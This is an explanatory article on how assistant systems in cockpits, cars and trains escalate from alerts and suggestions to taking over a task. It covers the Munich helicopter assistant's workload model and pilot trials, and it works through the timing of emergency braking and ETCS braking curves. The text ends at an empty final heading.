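# Stepwise escalating intervention by assistant systems: from alerts and suggestions to machine takeover

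## What stepwise escalation is and why it is used

Stepwise escalating intervention is a way of designing machines that help people with demanding tasks such as flying, driving or prescribing drugs. The machine gives as little help as the situation allows and adds more only as need grows. Suppose a helicopter pilot forgets the checklist that precedes a landing. A box on the cockpit display points out the omission. If the pilot is too busy to work through the items, the box also has a button that completes them. If the pilot cannot manage even that and the danger is serious, the machine does the check itself and a synthetic voice announces it. Brand and Schulte built an assistant that can give all three kinds of help into a helicopter simulator in Munich and tried it out with military pilots, as they describe in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (2021).

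An *assistant system* is a machine that monitors a task a person normally does and helps on its own initiative. Its *escalation sequence* is the ordered set of levels through which it increases its intervention, and each level is a *step*.

An autopilot differs from an assistant system because it carries out the crew's commands even when they are wrong. Robson, Fairbanks and Shorthose (1995), in *Feasibility Study into an Intelligent Flight Path Monitor*, a report for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, give the example of a crew that enters a heading of 270 degrees instead of 27. The flight computer accepts the number, and over an ocean a long time can pass before anyone detects the error. Brand and Schulte see this as a general weakness of automation that only follows commands. Such automation handles one sub-function at a time, so only the human can catch a mistake about the objective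 of the whole flight. An assistant system works alongside the crew and has its own representation of that objective, so it can check the crew's commands against it.

### The three rules

Two engineers at the German armed forces' university in Munich, Onken and Schulte (2010), in *System-Ergonomic Design of Cognitive Automation*, put the principle into a short set of rules. The default is to let the crew work for as long as possible without interference. Then come the exceptions, in order:

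1. When the person's attention is elsewhere, direct it to the task that objectively matters most.
2. When the person is overtaxed all the same, change the situation into one that the person can handle again.
3. When the person is fundamentally unable to do the task and failure would cost too much, take the task on, as a last resort.

Under the third rule, the machine takes over a task only if the task is dangerous and the pilot cannot do it. If the pilot cannot manage a harmless task, the machine leaves it undone. Under the second rule, the machine can relieve an overtaxed person by offering a ready-made solution. It can also simplify the display or automate a related task so that the person can focus on the important one.

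The rules grew out of cockpit assistants that Onken's group developed in the 1990s. Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, quote only the first two, from Onken's 1993 conference paper. The early assistants fit these two rules. The first, the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), flew in a test aircraft in June and July 1994. Robson and colleagues describe a half-hour demonstration in the Munich simulator, in which CASSY issued messages such as "CHECK GEAR" when the aircraft's configuration did not suit the phase of flight. After a simulated engine failure, it displayed several new routes in different colours, and the pilot picked one by voice. CASSY could also set radio frequencies or operate the landing gear, but only when the crew asked.

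CASSY's military successor, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), compared the pilot's actions with a model of what a pilot should do at that moment. Lenz and Onken explain that CAMA gave a warning and proposed a correction if it classified a difference as an error, but changed its own plan to match if it classified the difference as a deliberate choice. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) presented both systems as a complement to the crew. On these accounts, neither took a task away from a pilot uninvited, and machine action as a last resort looks like a later addition to the principle.

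In the first rule, "objectively" most important means, in practice, most important according to the machine's model of the situation. This is a difficulty when a system such as CAMA has to sort errors from intentions, because a pilot who leaves the planned route may have lost track of it or may be flying around a thunderstorm. CASSY waited until one explanation looked most likely and then asked the pilot to confirm it. Lenz and Onken allowed for the crew rejecting a proposal because of factors that nobody had considered when designing the system. That possibility is a large part of the case for leaving the person in charge.

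### Steps, levels and functions

An *alert* directs attention to a problem and leaves both the choice and the action to the person. A *suggestion* is a specific proposed action the person may accept or decline. A *hard stop* prevents an action or allows it only with a third party's approval, as when ordering software refuses a prescription until a pharmacist agrees. In a *machine takeover*, the assistant system carries out the action itself. The word "machine" is needed because research on automated driving uses "takeover" for the opposite event, when the human resumes control. In a *human override*, the person dismisses an alert or cancels the machine's action.

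Researchers use levels of automation to compare how much each step hands to the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-point scale for remotely operated underwater vehicles, and the scale has since spread to most fields where people supervise machines. The table follows the condensed wording in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the human factors standard published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The right-hand column adds the nearest step of an escalation sequence.

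| Level | What the machine does | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Offers every available option | Between alert and suggestion |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Between alert and suggestion |
| 4 | Proposes one option | Suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out the option if the person approves | Suggestion with a one-button fix |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Machine takeover, with time for a human override |
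| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Machine takeover |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Machine takeover, unannounced |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own criteria call for it | Machine takeover, unannounced |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement | Full automation, outside any sequence |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most. At level 5 the machine acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it in time, so silence counts as consent instead of refusal. Level 6 can therefore rescue someone who has fainted, for whom level 5 is useless, but it can also impose an unwanted action on someone who was merely too busy to stop it.

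The scale has no separate level for alerts. A machine that flashes "CHECK GEAR" offers no options and performs no action, which would put it at level 1, even though it has read the position of the landing gear and compared it with the phase of flight. The scale mostly measures who decides and who acts, and captures little of the work that comes before a decision.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A machine that issues alerts does much of the gathering and analysing but leaves deciding and acting to the person. A machine that makes suggestions also helps decide, though the person can refuse, and one that offers a one-button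 fix carries out the action once the person approves it. In a takeover, the machine performs all four functions. A hard stop is harder to classify because the machine decides that one action is wrong but leaves the person to find an alternative.

Of the four functions, an assistant system is already performing two in full, gathering and analysing information, long before its first alert. Users can therefore learn something from the absence of an alert, or think they can. Escalation increases only the machine's share of deciding and acting, and only for the duration of one problem. The levels in the table, by contrast, describe designs that a builder might choose once and keep.

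### Why not automate the whole task

One reason not to have the machine do the landing check every time, even if it can, is the effect on the person. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. The best-known change is the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which a person who only watches a machine work loses awareness and skill. According to the FAA chapter, pilots with this problem have poorer habits of scanning the instruments, a weaker sense of where the aircraft is, and fading manual skill, all of which make it hard to go back to flying by hand when the automation fails.

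Monitoring is also difficult. Attention declines during long periods of monitoring, in experts as well as novices. Monitoring takes a lot of mental effort and is often frustrating, and the FAA chapter rejects the common explanation that it is too dull. A design that gives the machine all the work and leaves a human to supervise therefore gives the human a job that people do badly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with a dynamic control task, examined the proposal that intermediate levels of automation could keep operators involved and so reduce out-of-the-loop problems. Stepwise escalation is based on the same hope. *Operator/Pilot Assistance*, an outline of research at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, states that the purpose of raising intervention levels with urgency is to involve the pilot actively.

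*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without checking. The FAA chapter divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person accepts the machine's decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where the automation fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. Early training may reduce errors of commission in new users, but it seems to do less for errors of omission or for the errors of experts.

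Assistant systems that escalate can still have these problems. A pilot who has learned that the machine always catches a forgotten checklist has a reason to stop worrying about checklists, so a reliable last step may encourage the inattention that the early steps are meant to correct. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) argues that artificial intelligence in air traffic management brings the problems already known from automation research and makes them larger.

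The machine may also be wrong. The FAA chapter advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. That seems to conflict with the third Munich rule, which permits machine action where failure would be serious. The two are compatible only if uncertainty is considered separately from the seriousness of failure. High stakes are a reason for a machine takeover when the right action is clear and the person cannot perform it, as when an F-16's automatic system pulls the fighter up just before it hits the ground. When the right action is uncertain, high stakes are a reason against takeover, because a machine that acts anyway can cause the disaster. The third rule covers the person's ability and the seriousness of failure but not the machine's ability, so a designer has to add that condition.

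### Why not stop at warnings

A simpler design would only alert the person. Aviation has tried this on a large scale. Ground proximity warning systems, developed in the 1970s, sound an alarm when an aircraft comes too close to terrain, and Robson and colleagues credit them with reducing the rate at which crews flew working aircraft into the ground. Two decades later, such crashes still caused about half of all deaths in aviation accidents. The early equipment gave many false alarms, so crews lost confidence in it, and it could fail to warn a crew that was trying to land where there was no runway. The share of deaths therefore does not prove that crews heard the alarm and failed to act.

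A more basic limit is that an alert works only if the person who receives it acts on it. Someone who has lost consciousness cannot respond at all. In *disengagement*, the person's eyes, hands or attention have left the task, and an alert may bring them back. An overloaded person is in some ways the hardest case, because they are fully engaged and still unable to take anything in. Robson and colleagues note that spoken warnings are among the first things a crew under heavy workload stops hearing, which is why CASSY repeated its spoken messages as text. Even a pilot who does take in the warning now has one more task when there were already too many. The second and third rules are meant for people in these three states.

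### Too early and too late

The designer therefore has to decide when the machine should intervene. If it intervenes early, it displaces a person who would have coped. This is a *nuisance intervention*, meaning an alert, block or takeover that the person did not need. Robson and colleagues distinguish nuisance alarms, which occur when equipment works as specified and the pilot is following an accepted safe procedure, from false alarms, which come from a fault that can be repaired. Nuisance alarms result from where the designer set the threshold. They do more than annoy, because people who hear too many needless alarms come to ignore them or switch them off.

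To prevent a harm, a machine must act by the *last safe moment*, the latest time at which its own action can still prevent it. A person needs longer than a machine to notice, understand and act, so an alert is useful only if it comes well before that moment. But the earlier the alert comes, the less certain it is that the person needed it.

It can be hard to decide whether a milder caution should come before a warning. The Ground Collision Avoidance System, a terrain-warning prototype of the 1990s, warned crews 15 to 30 seconds ahead in cruise and 5 to 10 seconds ahead on approach, with no earlier caution. Its designers had found that a caution a full minute ahead led pilots to investigate the cause when they should have been steering away. Robson and colleagues pointed out that, without a caution, the system did nothing for the crew's awareness on approach until the last ten seconds.

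An escalation sequence is meant to avoid this choice by spreading the intervention over time. Mistakes in the early steps usually do little harm, since a needless alert takes only a glance, while a needless machine takeover removes control from someone who was flying properly. The system can therefore take mild steps early, on weak evidence, and delay the takeover until the evidence is strong and little time is left. But the prototype's designers had found a flaw in this arrangement. A mild early step is low-risk only if the person does something useful in response, and their pilots, given a minute's notice, spent it looking for the cause.

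## Choosing the step that fits the situation

Brand and Schulte's helicopter assistant chooses its step by estimating how busy the crew is, because an overloaded pilot may miss an alert. An error in any part of the estimate affects the choice of step.

In the simulator, one pilot flies a transport helicopter by hand while the commander plans the mission and directs several reconnaissance drones. The drones take so much of the commander's attention that the pilot also has to do more of the other work in the helicopter. A general measure of strain, such as heart rate, might show that one of them was overloaded, but not which task was causing it, and the assistant must identify a task before it can lighten it. Brand and Schulte therefore describe workload in terms of tasks throughout.

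### The task model and the plan

The assistant represents the crew's work as a task model, a hierarchy of everything the crew might have to do. Honecker (2021), in *Aufgabenzentriertes Pilotenassistenzsystem mit maschineller Tätigkeitserkennung und Workload-Abschätzung*, a dissertation on the same assistant, counts 252 tasks. They range from broad tasks at the top, such as guiding the helicopter or managing the mission, to single actions at the bottom, such as lowering the landing gear. The assistant can detect 90 of these tasks when a person performs them. The rest are abstract groupings that structure the model and help with planning.

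For some tasks, the model also lists alternative versions that divide the work differently between human and machine. For example, setting the helicopter's systems for transit flight has three versions, from manual to automatic. These versions allow the assistant to relieve the crew of part of a task.

The mission plan is a sequence of tasks from the model that together achieve the objective. The assistant breaks each task into elementary actions and places them on a timeline, using the durations and constraints in the model. The timeline shows in detail what the crew should be doing at each moment, and the assistant compares this with what they are actually doing.

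### Inferring what the crew is doing

The assistant cannot directly observe what a pilot is thinking about, so it infers the pilot's current task from button presses, touchscreen inputs, control movements, gaze direction and speech. On average, about ten pieces of evidence bear on each detectable task. The assistant treats a button press as free of error. A glance is weaker evidence, but it often comes before the button press and so speeds up recognition. For some purely mental tasks, a glance is the only evidence.

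Honecker combines the evidence using a simplified form of Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates evidence against something from a lack of evidence. Each task has three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the pilot is doing it, doubt, and ignorance. If a glance at the radio panel and the sound of the pilot's voice each give a belief of 0.4 and leave 0.6 as ignorance, together they reduce the ignorance to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and raise the belief to 0.64. The assistant counts a task as part of the current activity once belief passes 0.5, so in this example it needs both signs. Evidence also counts for less over time, at a rate that depends on the task.

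### Predicting a workload peak

Each task in the model has a demand vector, eight numbers for the mental resources it uses. Seeing, hearing and thinking each have a spatial and a verbal channel, and responding has one channel for the hands and one for the voice. Each number ranges from 0, meaning no load, to 1, meaning any further demand would overload the channel. The simplest way to forecast whether the pilot needs help is to add up the demands of all current tasks in each channel and assume that the pilot does if any total exceeds 1.

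Tasks also interfere with each other, some pairs more than others. Honecker takes the strength of the interference from a conflict matrix by the psychologist Christopher Wickens. Two spoken responses conflict at 1.0 and two visual-spatial demands at 0.8, but a visual-spatial demand and a spoken response conflict at only 0.2. Honecker divides all these values by 4.175, the average row total of the matrix, because the unscaled figures soon add up to impossibly large conflicts. The load that a task places on a channel is then:

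load = demand ÷ (1 − conflict with the other tasks)

The assistant calculates the conflict by multiplying the demands of every other task by the matching matrix values and adding the results. It then adds the loads in each channel and uses the highest total as the overall workload, so spare capacity in one channel cannot make up for a shortage in another.

In an invented example, a pilot studies two maps at once, and each task places a demand of 0.5 on visual-spatial perception and none on anything else. Adding the demands gives 1.0, which is exactly the limit. But the conflict for each task is 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 4.175, or about 0.1, which raises each load to about 0.55 and the total to 1.1, an overload. If the second task were talking instead, the fullest channel would reach only 0.51, so under this model the pilot could do both.

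The assistant runs the same calculation along the timeline of planned tasks and marks any period above the threshold as a coming workload peak. In one example from Brand and Schulte, the forecast exceeds the threshold when the crew enters its operating area, because the many small tasks of entry coincide with mission planning.

The results are less reliable than the precision of the arithmetic suggests. Two development engineers estimated the parameters of the task model, including the demand vectors. The assistant used the same figures for every pilot, though even pilots with similar training and experience differed widely in how demanding they found a task. The model also badly underestimated how much the crew had to listen. Honecker considers the formula mathematically unsatisfactory but good enough for a rough estimate.

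### From trigger to step

Three things can trigger an intervention. The first is a neglected task, which the plan required by now but nobody has done. The second is a present or predicted workload peak. The third is an unforeseeable critical event, such as a system failure, a new enemy position or a threat to a drone.

A trigger establishes that something is wrong but not how much help the crew needs. The assistant traces the trigger back to the task that would solve the problem, and then works through three questions:

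1. *Is the crew already working on that task?* If so, there is no need to point the problem out, though the assistant may still simplify the work of a crew that is overtaxed.
2. *If not, could the crew take the task on as well?* The assistant adds the demands of the missing task to those of the current activity and recalculates the workload.
3. *If the crew could not manage it, is the risk high or extreme?* Only then may the assistant carry out the task itself.

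The answers lead to the following kinds of help.

| What the assistant finds | Help in the cockpit | Equivalent step |
|---|---|---|
| The crew has missed the problem but has capacity for it | Attention guiding: a box on the display, with the relevant objects highlighted | Alert |
| The crew is overtaxed, or one more task would overtax it | Simplification: a shortcut button that carries out the proposed solution | Suggestion with a one-button fix |
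| The crew is overtaxed, or one more task would overtax it | Simplification: more automation of a task | Anything from a suggestion to a machine takeover |
| The crew cannot manage the task and the risk is high or extreme | Task adoption: the machine acts and announces what it has done | Machine takeover |

Honecker describes a case of attention guiding. A crew was about to leave its operating area, but the pilot had not made the required radio call. The radio page on his display began to flash pink. According to the gaze data, he looked at it. He started the call immediately afterwards. He had the capacity to act and needed only a reminder.

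Another pilot mixed up an item on the after-takeoff checklist and switched the landing lights on where enemies might see them. He was flying low, which left him little capacity for another manual task, so the assistant added a shortcut to its message that let him turn the lights off by pressing a button on the control stick.

### The missed checklist

The most detailed case in Brand and Schulte begins in a landing zone with enemy troops approaching from the south. The helicopter is so heavily loaded that the pilot has to exceed the limit for continuous engine power to take off. The planned route goes southwest, then turns sharply north. Immediately after takeoff, the pilot has to complete a checklist, which matters more than usual because completing it also switches on the electronic warfare system that helps protect the helicopter.

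He doesn't do it. Two of the three parts of the task are still open in the detailed plan. The assistant also detects that he is flying the takeoff and working out his position on the map, both of which draw heavily on spatial perception and thinking. It classifies the situation as a workload peak.

The pilot is not working on the checklist and has no capacity for it, and the danger is serious enough to permit the strongest intervention. The assistant searches the task model for a task it could automate further, finds the three versions of the transit configuration, and switches from the manual version to the automatic one, so the machine sets the systems itself.

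The pilot approved of the intervention, giving it 6 on a seven-point scale for support, timing, reasonableness and fit with the situation, and 5 for clarity. But Honecker reports that in the interview afterwards, the pilot said he had been so busy that he had not noticed the assistant's action at all. He can therefore only have rated it in hindsight, after learning that it had happened.

The outcome was right, and the pilot's failure to notice the takeover suggests that an alert would have achieved nothing. But the design relies on announcing every machine takeover so that the crew knows the state of the helicopter, and this pilot in effect received no announcement. The people who most need a machine takeover are probably also the least likely to take in the announcement.

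### What the pilots thought of it

Seven experienced military helicopter pilots flew the trials in four crews after about two days of training. One of the seven served as both commander and pilot. Well-trained pilots make few errors under normal workload, so the researchers packed the missions with sudden threats and changes of plan to produce errors for the assistant to correct.

Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions in detail with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84% of them and found 87% useful. They judged the type of intervention appropriate in 93% of cases but clearly understood it in only 78%, so in about ten cases they were unsure what kind of help they were getting. They found the timing appropriate in 78% but had enough time to solve the problem in only 67%. The assistant took away too much work in 11% of cases and gave too little support in 14%.

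These figures show that experienced users found the help acceptable. They don't show that crews fly better with the assistant than without it, because there was no comparison condition. Brand and Schulte tested no hypotheses and call their approach explorative, with realistic conditions but little experimental control. The 45 interventions were spread over seven people, so they are not 45 independent results, and the pilots rated the assistant in sessions with its developers.

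Brand and Schulte report that the assistant prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. This is the strongest evidence in its favour because it concerns outcomes rather than opinions. But without flights in which the assistant stayed silent, it is unclear how often a pilot would have noticed in time. And because the missions were designed to provoke errors, they can't show how often the assistant would interrupt needlessly in ordinary flights.

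The gap between 93% and 78% may be easier to close than the others. Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018), in *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, found that making the assistant's behaviour more transparent improved situation awareness. It also made the assistant seem more intelligent and human, which may not be a benefit if it encourages pilots to stop checking its work. Brand and Schulte propose that the assistant announce how it plans to divide the tasks.

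### Later work by the Munich group

Since 2021 the group has put much of its effort into the inputs, especially estimating what the pilot is aware of. Schwerd's dissertation, *Maschinelle Abschätzung von Situationsbewusstsein zur Umsetzung eines adaptiven Assistenzsystems* (2023), addresses this problem. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, had pilots control growing numbers of drones and measured how quickly their gaze responded to questions about where the drones were. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's project outline *Adaptive Pilot Assistance* describes an assistant that combines psychological models with physiological measurements, a combination Honecker had listed as an open problem.

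Schwerd and Schulte (2022), in *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, used gaze to trigger alerts in a simulated fighter cockpit and tested the system with three pilots. The pilots liked it in realistic task settings, but it gave no useful help when they wanted to concentrate on a single task. Although the sample is very small, the difficulty is real, because a pilot who has deliberately put other tasks aside produces much the same sensor readings as one who has forgotten them. The helicopter assistant's first check, whether the crew is working on the problem, does not distinguish the two.

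In *Herausforderungen bei der Entwicklung eines adaptiven Assistenzsystems im NGWS*, Brand (2023) still argues for the basic approach, here for a planned European combat aircraft system. The assistant should take the crew's mental state into account and automate some tasks further when the crew needs its capacity for others. Brand was by then joint head of HAT.tec, which develops such systems, so the paper is not an independent assessment.

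### How many steps, and in what order

The helicopter assistant nominally has three steps, with two versions of the middle one, but the steps are hard to tell apart in practice. Brand and Schulte describe the checklist case as one where the assistant could use its strongest intervention, while Honecker classifies the same event as task simplification. In another case, a commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next stretch of the route. The assistant told the planning software to start making proposals, which is simplification. Because time was short, it then accepted the proposal on the commander's behalf, which is effectively a machine takeover.

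If the developers can describe one action in two ways, pilots are unlikely to classify it more reliably during a takeoff. More steps allow a closer fit to the situation, but they also give the crew more to tell apart. It would probably help to define steps by what the person has to do next (look, approve or nothing) instead of by the technique the machine uses, since "more automation" can mean any of the three.

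The assistant in this design also goes straight to the step it judges right for each trigger, instead of working through the steps in order, so its first intervention can be a machine takeover. This saved time in the checklist case, but pilots in the trials found it hard to predict what the assistant would do, and some expected the same problem with any system that adapts to workload.

A less obvious drawback of Brand and Schulte's three questions is that they don't consider whether the crew has already ignored an alert. In a system that climbs its steps in order, an unanswered alert is evidence that something is wrong with the person. If a pilot faints, his inactivity makes the estimated workload low, so on the second question he appears to have plenty of capacity. The questions alone would therefore lead to an alert. The method measures overload well enough to be useful, but a designer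 who also wants to detect incapacity has to add a check on whether the person responds.

### When the inferred activity is wrong

All three questions depend on knowing what the crew is doing, and this is the weakest part of the system. Honecker had pilots watch recordings of selected parts of their missions and name the tasks they had been working on. The assistant had recognised only 50 to 60% of them. It also reported tasks that the pilots had not named, on average about one at any given moment for the pilot flying and one and a half for the commander.

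Honecker regards these results as a lower limit, because pilots misremember and because the scoring counted nearly correct answers as wrong. In a simpler trial, pilots flew a circuit around an airfield while the assistant announced its conclusions aloud, and they put its accuracy at 87%. Honecker still concludes that safety-critical use would need accuracy close to 100%.

The effect on the choice of step depends on the kind of error. If the assistant fails to detect that the pilot is already doing a task, it may issue a needless alert or start on the task itself. This happened occasionally in the trials and confused the crews. Missing work also makes the assistant underestimate how busy the pilot is. For example, it could not detect when a pilot was listening to a voice on the radio, so a pilot absorbed in a long message would seem free to deal with an alert when he needed a simpler task.

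The opposite error can keep the assistant from intervening when it should. When a pilot's eyes sweep quickly across several displays, the gaze tracker may register tasks that he isn't thinking about. If one of them is the neglected task, the system wrongly registers it as being handled. Honecker reduced but could not eliminate this problem by tuning the detection of steady gaze. Pilots' personal habits can also cause errors. One pilot carried out all his checks first and then ticked off the whole list at once, and the model, which ignores the order of events, could count the same check twice or miss it.

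The assistant weights each task's demands by the lower limit of its belief that the pilot is doing the task, so uncertainty lowers the estimated workload and favours milder steps. This is a sensible default for a machine that should stay in the background, but a poor one when danger is close.

It would be safer to base the early steps on the pilot's inferred activity, since a mistake there distracts the pilot only briefly, and to base machine takeover mainly on things the machine can measure directly, such as the position of the landing gear and the height above the ground. If the gear is still up seconds before touchdown, there is reason for the machine to lower it whatever the pilot is doing.

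## Finding the last safe moment and working back from it

If a helicopter's landing gear needs six seconds to extend, a machine that starts lowering it five seconds before touchdown is too late. Designers therefore time an escalation sequence backwards. They start with the last safe moment for the machine to act and move it earlier to allow for uncertainties, such as whether the road is slippery. To find the latest useful time for an alert, they then subtract the time a person needs to react, and a little more because people usually brake less hard than a machine can.

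*The Safety Shell* (2023) presents a design for automated cars in which software calculates how much longer the car could stay on its current path before it would need an emergency manoeuvre to avoid an unreasonable risk. The less time left, the more urgent the intervention. The software sets the time to zero both when the car must act at once and when no manoeuvre would work any longer, so a value of zero doesn't guarantee that braking will prevent a crash.

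### A worked example

Suppose a car is closing on a stationary one at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its automatic brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow it at 8 m/s². The distance it needs is:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 20 m/s, the car needs 31 m to stop when the machine brakes, with 6 m covered before the brakes act and 25 m during braking. It would cover that distance in 1.55 seconds at full speed. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 30 m + 33 m = 63 m. The alert must therefore come about 1.6 seconds before the machine has to brake, which is the time the car takes to cover the extra 32 m.

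| Driver's reaction time | Distance the driver needs | How long before machine braking the alert must come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 47 m | 0.8 s |
| 1.5 s | 63 m | 1.6 s |
| 2.5 s | 83 m | 2.6 s |

The shortest reaction time comes from *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle* (2021), which gives it as the time a human driver takes to notice a braking event and respond. The other two are assumptions. Each extra second of reaction time moves the alert one second earlier, while the driver's weaker braking accounts for only 0.4 seconds, so the alert's timing depends mostly on which driver it is designed for. An alert timed for the fastest driver in the table comes too late for the slowest. If it is timed for the slowest, everyone gets it at 83 m, when many drivers are about to brake anyway.

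UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic braking in cars and light vans, requires the warning to come 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. On the figures above, that is enough time at 20 m/s only for the fastest driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Australia proposed dropping this requirement, and industry was willing to replace it with a warning no later than the start of braking. Australia withdrew the proposal in June 2026 after others raised safety concerns. A warning that arrives with the braking can help the driver understand what the car is doing, but it leaves no time for the driver to act first.

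UN Regulation 131 (EUR-Lex version) likewise requires systems on lorries and buses to detect a possible collision, warn the driver and brake. *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* (Seiniger, 2021) illustrates the sequence with a passenger car and marks two points, 3.8 and 2.2 seconds before impact. If these are the warning and the start of braking, the gap is 1.6 seconds, the same as for the middle driver in the table.

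None of these distances includes a margin. If the road might be slippery enough to limit braking to 6 m/s², and the sensor might overstate the distance by 2 m, the machine has to brake at 41 m instead of 31 m. On a dry road with an accurate sensor, this is half a second earlier than necessary.

### Why automatic brakes act late

A driver can also steer. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2 ÷ 5), or about 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels 18 m. So between 31 m and 18 m from the obstacle, braking alone can no longer prevent the crash, but a driver who is already turning the wheel still can. This doesn't help a driver who hasn't noticed the obstacle, because a reaction time of 1.5 seconds raises the distance needed for steering to 48 m. But the machine may be unable to tell whether a driver hasn't noticed the obstacle or is about to change lanes.

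According to Seiniger, of Germany's federal highway research institute, automatic brakes act late partly because they cannot reliably detect what the driver intends, and braking for no reason can endanger the traffic behind. They can safely intervene once the driver can no longer steer clear, which is about 1 second before impact for cars and 2 seconds for trucks. Trucks are less maneuverable, so their drivers lose the option of steering sooner and their automatic brakes can start earlier.

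The time needed to steer clear hardly changes with speed, while the time needed to brake grows with it. With the figures in the example, the two are equal at about 34 km/h. Below that speed, the machine can wait until it is too late to steer clear and still stop in time. Above it, braking that late slows the car but doesn't prevent the collision. At 72 km/h, if the machine waits until the car is 18 m from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 52 km/h, with roughly half its original energy. That is still much better than not braking.

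The simple calculation also overestimates the driver's ability to avoid a crash, because it treats the car as a point that can accelerate sideways instantly. Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, compared four vehicle models and found that the three simpler ones misjudged the intervention time in some conditions. Their method checks first whether braking would avoid the crash and then whether steering would. It can use either the car's limits or drivers' comfort limits.

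The machine can act sooner if it takes comfort limits into account. People rarely plan to brake violently, so a driver who can now avoid a crash only by doing so probably hasn't seen it coming. If comfortable braking means 4 m/s², a driver at 20 m/s has to start braking 50 m from the obstacle. If the driver has done nothing by then and can't comfortably steer round the obstacle either, the machine can brake 19 m before its own last safe moment. This reasoning fails for some drivers, who brake late and hard on purpose.

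Several designs search directly for a remaining escape. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reviews one method that calculates which steering, braking and accelerating manoeuvres are still possible, and brakes when none are left. Such searches identify the last safe moment more precisely than a single number such as the time to collision. The paper's proposed monitor nevertheless relies on simple braking metrics, because a small on-board computer can evaluate them predictably.

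The machine can also start by braking gently instead of waiting. The four prototype algorithms in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019), meant to protect cyclists and pedestrians, all brake at 4 m/s² when impact is between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds away, and reserve full braking at 9 m/s² for later. One triggers full braking based on the time to collision alone. Another also waits until the car can no longer swerve, and a third until neither the car nor the cyclist can. The fourth steers if braking wouldn't prevent the collision, and if steering wouldn't either, it brakes to soften the impact. Gentle braking does little harm if it proves unnecessary, and it slows the car early if the danger is real.

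### Five limits on a train

A train cannot steer round anything, and a fast one needs kilometres to stop. The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises the driver with an escalation sequence that its specifications define down to the second. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the EU's railway agency, explains how the on-board computer starts from the point where the train must stop or slow down and works back along the track. It first calculates a curve of speed against distance for a train under emergency braking. From the current speed, it then works out several times a second where it would have to command the emergency brake, and places the other limits before that point. An approaching train meets them in this order:

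1. *Indication.* The display invites the driver to brake, early enough to apply the ordinary service brake before the permitted speed starts to fall.
2. *Permitted speed.* A driver who is over this speed still has time to brake before the machine does.
3. *Warning.* A sound tells the driver that the train is too fast.
4. *Service brake intervention.* The computer applies the service brake. This limit is optional, and its purpose is to avoid frequent emergency braking, which can damage the train and the track.
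5. *Emergency brake intervention.* The computer commands the emergency brake, whatever the driver is doing.

The first three are alerts, although the permitted speed comes close to a suggestion because it shows the driver what speed to aim for. The last two are machine takeovers of different strength. Some older systems react only after a train has passed a red signal, which ERA compares to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

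ERA's numerical examples, which all assume a 1% downhill slope and leave out the optional fourth limit, show how much of the distance is allotted to the driver.

| Train | Speed | Indication to permitted speed | Permitted speed to emergency brake | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed passenger | 300 km/h | 9 s, 750 m | 4 s, 333 m | 7,513 m |
| Passenger, detailed brake data | 160 km/h | 9 s, 400 m | 4 s, 178 m | 2,107 m |
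| The same train, one overall brake figure | 160 km/h | 9 s, 400 m | 4 s, 178 m | 2,464 m |
| Freight, faster-acting brakes | 160 km/h | 15.3 s, 680 m | 4 s, 178 m | 2,961 m |
| Freight, slower-acting brakes | 100 km/h | 19.7 s, 547 m | 4 s, 111 m | 2,189 m |

On the high-speed train, the driver's 13 seconds take up 1,083 m, or 14% of the total. The remaining 6.4 km lie beyond the point at which the computer would have commanded the emergency brake. On the slow freight train, the driver's 19.7 seconds take up 30% of the total. ERA calculates the 19.7 seconds as 4 seconds plus 80% of the time the service brake needs to build up force, so the driver has to act early mostly because the brakes are slow.

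These times are fixed assumptions about drivers, like the 1.5 seconds in the car example. ETCS does not lengthen them for a tired driver or shorten them for one who already has a hand on the brake.

### The price of margins

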